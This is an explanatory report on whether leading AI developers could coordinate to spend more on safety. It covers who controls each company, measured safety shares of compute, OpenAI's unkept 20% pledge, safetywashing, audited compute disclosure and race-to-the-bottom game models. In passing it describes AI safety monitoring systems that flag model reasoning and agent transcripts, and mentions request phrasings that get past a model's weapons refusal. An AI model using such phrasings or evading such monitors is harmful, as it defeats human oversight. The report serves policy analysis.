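# Coordination among leading AI developers on safety investment, and what a seat at the table is worth to safety advocates

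## Who would have to coordinate, and on what?

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. As of December 2026, they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX's AI division, formerly a separate company called xAI. Each competes with the other four and decides for itself how much to spend on preventing harm from its models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that leaders in the field have been warning that AI is advancing faster than the ability to keep it safe. Could the companies get more spent on safety by coordinating? And do people who want more spent gain anything from a seat, meaning a recognised place in a decision that affects the spending?

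### The companies and the people who control them

Control matters here because somebody has to be able to commit a company to an agreement, and to keep it committed when investors object.

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion from investors in a round that put its value at about $852 billion, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time.
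- Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes a divided form of control: the founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors.
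- Google belongs to Alphabet and pays for its AI work largely out of its advertising business. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52% of the votes, by the count in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of an investor network.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also has a large business to draw on: Meta (2026) reported revenue of $56.3 billion for the first quarter of the year. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than 61% of the votes, according to a similar proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.
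- SpaceX, the rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion in its own stock market listing in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Elon Musk kept more than 82% of the votes after the listing, by the prospectus figure in JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026). That is enough to elect the whole board.

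These companies also own stakes in and supply one another. Google and Microsoft both bought Anthropic shares in the November private sale, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). So the firms already negotiate with each other over very large sums. These ties don't obviously favour safety, because Google and Microsoft both profit when Anthropic sells more AI.

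Formally, about two dozen people could commit all five companies: Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin, Anthropic's seven founders and four sitting trustees, and the nine or so directors of the OpenAI Foundation. In practice the number is larger. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Employees and investors can apparently block some decisions that the charter leaves to the board.

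### Chinese and open-weight developers

The five are all American, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also matter. Their models are some months behind the best American ones, but they make the strongest open-weight models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it.

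The Chinese companies are some months behind the American ones, which limits what the American companies can do alone. Agreeing to a few extra weeks of testing before each release would hardly change who is ahead, but agreeing to pause development for a year probably would.

An agreement among companies that keep their weights private would leave out open-weight models, which are a large part of what people run. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't watch for misuse of the copies, add safeguards to them or switch them off, as a company can when it runs a model on its own servers. Users can also retrain the copies to remove the safeguards, so testing before release is the last chance to catch a problem.

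Open-weight development has wealthy backers in the United States as well. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The Information described the purchase as a way to build up open-source AI as a counterweight to Anthropic. Three months later Nvidia was one of seven buyers in Anthropic's private share sale, so it has a financial interest in both open-source AI and Anthropic.

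### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment is what a developer puts into preventing harm from its models. It has four parts, only one of which is money.

A developer can spend money on outside help, such as a contract with biology specialists who spend a month trying to get a model to help with a weapon. It can also employ its own safety staff. Paul Christiano, for example, led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

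Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. A safety team needs it to train small models with deliberate flaws and see whether its methods find them, or to have one model check another's output. At the SpaceX contract's price of $1.25 billion a month, 1% of that capacity would cost $12.5 million a month. The safety team's share would also be unavailable for training the next model or serving customers.

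The last part is time before release. After training a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without help, before selling it. If the tests find one, the developer has to fix the model and test it again. The direct cost may be small, but the delay may let a rival release first.

The effect of an agreement depends on which of the four resources it covers. A company that has just raised $119.5 billion can probably double its outside grants easily. Experienced safety researchers are harder to find, whatever the salary, and any compute or weeks before release given to safety are taken from the effort to stay ahead. An agreement to spend more money could leave safety work with no more researchers, compute or time than before.

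One common measure is the safety share, which is safety investment as a fraction of a developer's research and development budget or of its compute. Published figures are sparse, and it is hard to decide what to count. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, to which Christiano contributed early work, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the method with alignment in mind, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. It is unclear whether a company should count that work as safety or as product development, and a company that wants to look careful has a reason to count it as safety.

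### Three things coordination can mean

People who argue about coordination between AI developers may have quite different activities in mind.

The mildest form of coordination is sharing knowledge. Suppose researchers at one company discover a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's refusal to help with weapons. The same trick may well work on other companies' models, so they tell their counterparts, who can then fix it too. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023 to work together on frontier safety. Sharing helps companies get more from each dollar they spend on safety, but it doesn't commit them to spend more, and a company that gets a rival's tests for free might reasonably decide to spend less on its own.

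Developers can also set common rules, under which each promises to do something specific, such as running a stated set of tests before releasing a model or letting outside auditors see the results. The White House Accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement of this kind. Because such rules set a minimum, they mostly affect the companies that were doing least, and a developer that already does more can sign without changing anything. The rules also tend to cover what outsiders can check. An auditor can more easily confirm that a test took place than judge whether good people ran it and had enough time.

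Companies could also coordinate on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. They might agree, for example, not to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute before a certain date. Pacing requires the largest sacrifice from companies, because they would give up revenue and possibly their lead. It would provide more time for safety work but wouldn't ensure that companies used the time that way. A company could use a six-month delay to work on product design and leave its safety team the same size.

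Who needs to take part depends on what is being coordinated. Two companies can usefully share knowledge even if no one else joins them. Common rules work best if they cover all the developers that sell to the same customers, since otherwise the careful ones lose business to the rest. A long-term limit on the pace of development would have to cover every developer close enough to overtake the others, which means the Chinese developers as well as the five American ones.

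### What a seat is

There are six main kinds of seat at the table, ranging from an advisory role to a vote on a board. In each, the other people involved in the decision expect the holder to be there. A journalist or a protester may influence a company a good deal without having a seat.

- A forum member belongs to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. The members are companies, so in practice the seat goes to whomever the company sends.
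- An adviser makes recommendations that someone else is free to reject. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated alternate decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
- A board director votes on how the company is run and helps choose its chief executive. Some directors have more specific powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which consists of Foundation directors, can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
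- An employee has daily knowledge of the work and can do it well, do it badly, object or leave. Formal votes for employees are rare. Anthropic has one: if a committee of the board rejects the trust's choice for one particular directorship, the staff decide, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).
- A funder supplies money, as an investor or a donor, and may attach conditions to it.
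- An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. The evaluator can see what is happening and report it, but does not decide anything.

Some of these parties have less influence than they seem to, most clearly the funders. Anthropic's public offering raised about $93.5 billion, but the people who bought the shares can together never cast more than 49.9% of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company warns them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. Investors had slightly more power before the listing, when preferred shareholders had elected one of the seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's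 corporate structure*). Now the founders' voting bloc decides all three board seats that the trust does not fill. An investor who wants Anthropic to spend more or less on safety can still make the case privately or sell the shares, but cannot force a change by voting.

Director seats give more influence, though directors' formal powers are incomplete. Anthropic's trust can choose most of the board, but Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, knew of no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the committee has explicit power to halt a release. But directors with that power can also have a strong reason to let a release go ahead, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and the Foundation's wealth depends on the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI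 Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the Foundation's interest at the end of 2025. Ellen Aprill, an expert in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Christiano's return to OpenAI in September 2026 shows how much a seat's influence depends on the exact kind of seat. Axios reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the OpenAI Foundation's more precise account, Christiano became a voting director of the Foundation and a member of its safety committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. An observer can hear the company's directors discuss budgets and release dates but can't vote on either. The safety committee has the power to stop a release.

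The appointment also limited Christiano's work in government. Christiano was a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests frontier models, and had worked there on evaluating them for abilities that bear on national security. On joining the Foundation, Christiano agreed to stay out of all the office's business with OpenAI and all its model evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

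## How much do developers spend on safety, and can anyone check?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July. It published the estimate days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's AI research its Claude models now do and how closely people oversee AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own).

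### What Anthropic counted

The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capability, or the compute for safety classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Leaving these out lowers the figure, and Anthropic calls it conservative. A broader definition of safety could have raised it considerably with no change in the company's work.

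Press reports differ on what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, which would be twice what safety got. 凤凰网 gives it as safety's share of AI-driven research, which would mean that safety got a larger share there than in research overall. The first reading is more likely, because Anthropic also discussed limiting the share of compute that AI research agents get, which would require knowing that share. Even then, the 6% and 12% can't be added together, because Claude can do safety research too and the two categories can overlap.

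A single week's figure depends heavily on what else was running. Suppose the safety teams use 6 units of compute out of 100. If a large training run starts the following Monday and adds 50 units, safety's share drops to 4%, even though the safety teams still use 6 units. The share may well rise in the weeks before a release, when testers are studying what a new model can do. So the estimate gives a rough sense of scale, but seeing a trend would take figures from many more weeks. Anthropic hopes to keep publishing these figures and expects them to change if developers do agree to slow down.

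Compute may also be a poor measure of effort. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher who spends a month studying one small model costs a lot in salary and little in chips, so a developer could use 6% of its compute for safety while assigning 10% or 20% of its research staff to it. Other safety work uses a lot of compute and very little human attention. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look, and that only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person.

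### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote a set share of resources to safety. It promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

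Those last three words fixed the amount, while OpenAI's total compute kept growing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the promised amount would have been under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two, even if OpenAI had delivered all of it. ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' published policies, notes that OpenAI also did not define how it would measure the compute, what period the commitment covered or how anyone would verify it.

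Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. One source told the magazine that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five people familiar with the team's work backed up his account and said the problem got worse after the board, including Sutskever, tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of the resignations, and Leike went to work on alignment at Anthropic.

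These accounts come from people close to a team that wanted more compute, as almost every research team does. But nobody had agreed how to measure the 20%, so it would have been hard for OpenAI to disprove the accounts or for Leike to hold the company to a number.

OpenAI's more recent figure is for monitoring its own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system, announced in September 2026, that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator. It covers all use of the company's Astra model, and all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running of trained models) that it monitors. The company did not say how much of its total compute it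 monitors, so outsiders can't work out from this figure what share goes to safety. Monitoring would use 2% of OpenAI's total compute if the monitored inference made up a tenth of that total, and 10% if it made up half.

### The case for a third

Three days after Leike's posts, the journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a much higher target. It called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The proposal got a good deal of attention because Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks.

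Their reasoning starts from several unsolved research problems. For example, nobody knew how to make sure a model is honest when people can't check its answers, or how to reliably work out what is happening inside it. Solving such problems takes years, so the funding has to come well before the dangerous systems do. Meanwhile, companies were putting huge sums into making models more capable, and by the article's estimate only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The article called for safety funding on a scale comparable with capability funding.

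The one-third target is a judgement about scale, and the article gives no calculation showing that a third would be enough and a quarter too little. The count of publications is also weak evidence about spending, because companies keep much of their research private. "Ethical use" is broad enough to include privacy, fairness and much ordinary legal compliance, so a company could get some way towards a third without hiring anyone to work on the problems the article lists. Comparing Anthropic's 6% with the target would be unfair to Anthropic, because the 6% covers only compute and uses a narrower definition of safety.

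It is also unclear whether a share is the right target. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so a constant safety share would mean spending about four times as much on safety compute each year. If safety is mainly a list of research problems, the absolute amount should matter most, and a company might reasonably let the share fall while the amount rises. The argument for a share is stronger if each new model brings new problems, or if the main danger is that capabilities get too far ahead of the methods for controlling them. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues were worried about the latter danger.

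### What one percentage point is worth

Converting a safety share into dollars requires choosing a total spending figure to apply it to. R&D World, a trade publication, reports Anthropic's research and development spending for the first half of 2026, which was higher than Merck's or Eli Lilly's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a figure for the same six months from the company's share prospectus, and Josh You gives the equivalent for the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses for that quarter. For OpenAI, The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) repeats a research spending figure that the Financial Times reported from audited accounts.

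| Denominator | Amount | One percentage point | One point at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research and development, first half of 2026 | $9.74 billion | $97 million | $195 million |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $89 million | $179 million |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | nearly $100 million | nearly $400 million |
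| Anthropic, operating expenses, third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion | $175 million | $700 million |
| OpenAI, research and development, 2025 | about $19 billion | $190 million | $190 million |

The first row is closest to what people usually mean by a safety share. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year in total, which may be a low guess for these companies, $195 million would pay for almost 200 of them for a year. The same money would buy less than five days of the computing capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. So an extra percentage point could make a large difference to a safety team that is short of people, but little difference to one that needs to run experiments on the largest models.

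Going from 6% to a third would cost about $5.3 billion a year at the first-half rate, if Anthropic's budget share matched its compute share. The cost would be higher now, because the company's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. Some of that rise is unrelated to research, since Nolan reports that the third quarter included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

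The July week fell in a quarter when Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about $770 million a week. If all of that had gone to research, the 6% would come to roughly $46 million. The true figure must be lower, since much of the compute was serving customers.

A developer could truthfully report shares of compute spent on safety that differ by a factor of nearly three, depending on what it counts as safety and which total it divides by. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a made-up example of what a developer might disclose: 64% of its compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 19% to serving customers, with most of the rest idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, safety gets 4% of all compute, or about 6% of research compute. If the classifiers also count as safety,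 it gets 8% of all compute, or 11% of the compute used for research and classifiers.

Dollar research budgets are a poor basis for calculating the share spent on safety at the other three frontier developers. Alphabet's budget also covers phones and self-driving cars, Meta's covers headsets, and SpaceX's covers rockets. Compute is a better basis for them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute each of the five companies uses for AI research and for inference, which gives outsiders a rough denominator. The developers would still have to disclose how much they spend on safety, and a figure from Google or Meta would be comparable with Anthropic's only if it excluded the same things.

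### Work that serves both purposes

Safety spending is hard to measure in large part because some work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes a model both safer and more useful. Anthropic counted none of this work as safety, but another company could count all of it.

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product or capability work as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed how easily this could happen with test results. The paper combined each model's scores on standard ability tests into one capability score, for dozens of language models, and found that results on many safety tests closely followed it. For instance, more capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a larger model in the usual way, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on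 safety. Other safety tests didn't follow this pattern. More capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, for example, because they tended to know more about making weapons.

That study was about benchmarks, but budgets have the same weakness, and a spending target would make it worse. A company that had promised to spend a third of its research budget on safety could meet the target most easily by reclassifying existing teams as safety teams. If the target were a share of compute, the company could also rerun the same safety tests far more often than necessary.

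One remedy is to define capabilities work rather than safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that would still work if companies tried to relabel what they do. They accept that nobody can draw the boundary accurately, and they think it is much better to count harmless work as capabilities research than to miss real capabilities research. They also think work that uses little compute can go in either category, because it hardly affects the total.

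Their rule would make safetywashing harder, but it has drawbacks as a measure of how much a company spends on safety. Work with mixed benefits would not count, even though some of it may do more for safety than research with no commercial use. A manager trying to raise the official safety share would have a reason to cut that work. The rule also ignores small workloads, and safety research often uses little compute. Westover and Sheffield designed the definition for limiting capabilities research, where ignoring small workloads hardly matters.

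### Checking the figures

Anthropic chose compute partly because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chips sit in large buildings, and the software that runs them can record every job. By contrast, an auditor has to rely mostly on a researcher's own account of how they divided the week between safety and product work.

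Anthropic describes its current measurements as prototypes and accepts that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes a way to supply both in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). Companies would regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to outside customers. Third-party auditors would then verify that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that no other compute is hidden from them.

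On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how it would work. Each company would keep a database of its workloads, recording how many hours chips spent on each one and details such as who ran it, on which model and with what data. The company would then sort the workloads into categories and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think a basic version would fail if companies had a strong reason to cheat, as they would during a slowdown. They estimate that extra auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

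That may be good enough for limiting capabilities research, which takes up most of the compute in the example, but it could be far too loose for safety research. If the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% that the example gives to all research outside capabilities, and auditors might not notice if a company halved its safety research.

Financial filings help somewhat with the denominator, because securities law makes Anthropic answerable for the research spending it reports in its share prospectus. Accounting rules don't require a separate line for safety, so outsiders still depend on what the company chooses to publish about it. Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor these same measurements. The evaluators could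 at least ask a researcher what a job was for if the database holds only the label someone at the company gave it.

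## Why might developers spend less on safety than they would all prefer?

Even if the people who run these companies, such as Amodei, want more caution, competition may keep each company from spending more on it. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to back an international framework for limiting the pace of development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they accept that no company can risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

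The employees are describing a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the argument in detail in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. Careful development takes money and time. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that cuts its safety work improves its own chances and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut theirs too. Once they have all cut safety work, each is roughly where it started in the race, but their systems are more dangerous.

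### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses to spend a lot or a little on safety. If they choose the same level, each has a 50% chance of winning. A firm that spends little can move faster, so it beats a high spender 80% of the time. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 20% if the winner spent little, or 5% if it spent a lot. A disaster destroys the prize, and each firm loses a further L, whichever firm caused it.

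The table gives the average payoffs, using numbers invented for illustration. If both firms spend a lot, each wins half the time and keeps the prize in 95% of those cases, which is worth 47.5 on average. Each also faces a 5% chance of losing L. If only one firm spends a lot, the chance of disaster is 80% × 20% + 20% × 5%, or 17%.

| Situation | Payoff | With L = 50 | With L = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
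| Each firm, if both spend a lot | 47.5 − 0.05L | 45 | 40 |
| Each firm, if both spend little | 40 − 0.2L | 30 | 10 |
| Low spender facing a high spender | 64 − 0.17L | 55.5 | 38.5 |
| High spender facing a low spender | 19 − 0.17L | 10.5 | −6.5 |

With L = 50, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. A firm that spends little gets 55.5 instead of 45 if its rival is careful, and 30 instead of 10.5 if its rival isn't. So both spend little and get 30 each, though each would get 45 if both were careful. Promises to be careful don't help by themselves, because a firm that believed its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own.

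With L = 150, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if confident that the other will. A firm facing a careful rival now gets 40 by being careful and 38.5 by cutting corners. But a firm facing a careless rival still does better by cutting corners, which gets it 10, than by being careful, which gets it −6.5. The firms can settle into both being careful or both cutting corners, and they may get stuck cutting corners just because neither trusts the other.

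The firms' incentives change at two values of L. A firm facing a careful rival is indifferent between being careful and cutting corners when 47.5 − 0.05L = 64 − 0.17L, which gives L = 137.5. Below that value, getting both firms to be careful requires changing the payoffs, for instance by fining firms that cut corners. Between that value and the second, each firm will be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be. A firm facing a careless rival is indifferent when 19 − 0.17L = 40 − 0.2L, which gives L = 700. Above that, each firm would spend a lot on safety whatever its rival did, so they would not need an agreement. The second value is much higher because a careful firm usually loses to a careless one, so its care only reduces the chance of disaster from 20% to 17%.

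The petition is consistent with either game, because employees would want everyone to slow down whether their companies were in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Which game the companies are in depends largely on how much they think they would lose in a disaster. A company can't lose more money than it has, and Askell and colleagues point out that this could lead it to give too little weight to the worst risks. If the prize is worth more than the whole company is today, L is below 100 in purely financial terms, and the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. L is much larger only if the people in charge also count harms that don't appear in the company's accounts, such as a threat to their own lives.

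Competition causes all of the underspending in this example. A firm with no rival would get 95 − 0.05L by spending a lot and 80 − 0.2L by spending little, so it would always spend a lot. A real monopolist might still spend less than the public would like, because much of the harm could fall on people who never bought its product.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues give a general rule for when a firm should cooperate, given how likely its rival is to do so. Suppose the rival cooperates with probability *p*. The firm's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if only the firm cooperates, *c* if only the firm defects and *d* if both defect. The firm should cooperate if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

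In the example with L = 150, a firm should spend a lot on safety only if it is at least 92% sure that its rival will too. That is a lot of confidence in a competitor whose safety spending outsiders can't check. With L = 400, the firm would need to be only 22% sure.

The rule implies five factors that favour cooperation, one for the probability and one for each payoff. The last column of the table shows how confident a firm would need to be if one payoff in the L = 150 example changed by 5 points in the direction that favours cooperation.

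| Factor | What it means | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm thinks the other is likely to cooperate (p) | 92%, unchanged |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more (*a*) | 72% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less (*b*) | 88% |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains less (*c*) | 72% |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse (*d*) | 88% |

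A firm facing a careful rival gains only 1.5 points by being careful itself, so a small change to *a* or *c* makes a large difference. Penalising a firm that takes advantage of a careful rival would be more useful here than compensating the rival afterwards.

Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They expected all of these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, the harm may fall on third parties, and regulators need a detailed understanding of a technology that its own developers find hard to interpret.

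They also had doubts about their starting assumption that being first to market is an advantage. Companies that enter later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries this is worth more than being first. So they presented the paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. Repeated competition also encourages spending on safety, because a firm that cuts corners on one model may find that its rivals stop cooperating on the next. But that threat would be weaker if a single system could put its developer far ahead of everyone else, because later rounds might not matter.

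### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Real companies choose among many levels of safety, and they have some idea of how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that includes both.

In one model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

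Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium at each of three levels of information. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/µ. But its project is also slightly more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

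If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the safety level becomes *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ (delta), matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

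With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' progress can raise the danger because the leader learns when the race is close. A team that knows nothing has to choose the same safety level whether or not the race is close, and in the two-team examples it chooses complete safety. A leader that can see a rival just behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions almost to nothing. A leader that can see it is far ahead will be safer, but in these examples it can't be safer than the uninformed teams, which were already completely safe.

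This result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which weakens any argument from it against making developers publish their progress. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) generalised the model to include luck. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads nearly always decide the race. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because competitors who discover they are far apart compete less, and those who are close gain too little from cutting corners to justify the risk. *Information in risky technology races*, a shorter account of the work, notes that top AI labs regularly published results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the original model's prediction.

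In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's precautions also affect the risk. This makes the race more dangerous overall, because each competitor gets less of the benefit of its own care. This assumption may fit AI companies better, since several of them have powerful models in use at the same time.

### When safety gets cheaper

Making safety cheaper may not solve the problem, according to a model built by Robert Trager with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Suppose researchers publish an inexpensive way to make AI systems more reliable, which every developer can use. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that the discovery makes a system safer at any given level of performance, but it also lets a firm push performance further for the same risk. Competition gives the firm a reason to do so. Psychologists and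 economists call this risk compensation. With seat belts it usually cancels only part of the benefit, but competition between firms can cancel all of it.

In the two-firm game, a safety discovery can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose L = 150, and the firms trust each other and both spend a lot on safety, with a 5% chance of disaster. A discovery then halves the chance of disaster at both levels of safety spending, to 2.5% if the winner is careful and 10% if it is careless. If both firms stay careful, each now gets 45 instead of 40. But a firm that cuts corners against a careful rival now gets 59.25 instead of 38.5, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms cut corners, each gets 30, and the chance of disaster doubles from 5% to 10%.

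If both firms had been cutting corners from the start, the same discovery would have lowered the danger from 20% to 10%, because they could not have cut any more. Modeling Cooperation makes a similar point about the full model, where cheaper safety reliably helps when firms are already pushing performance as far as is practical. Firms that had been holding back on performance may respond to a small improvement in safety by pushing performance further.

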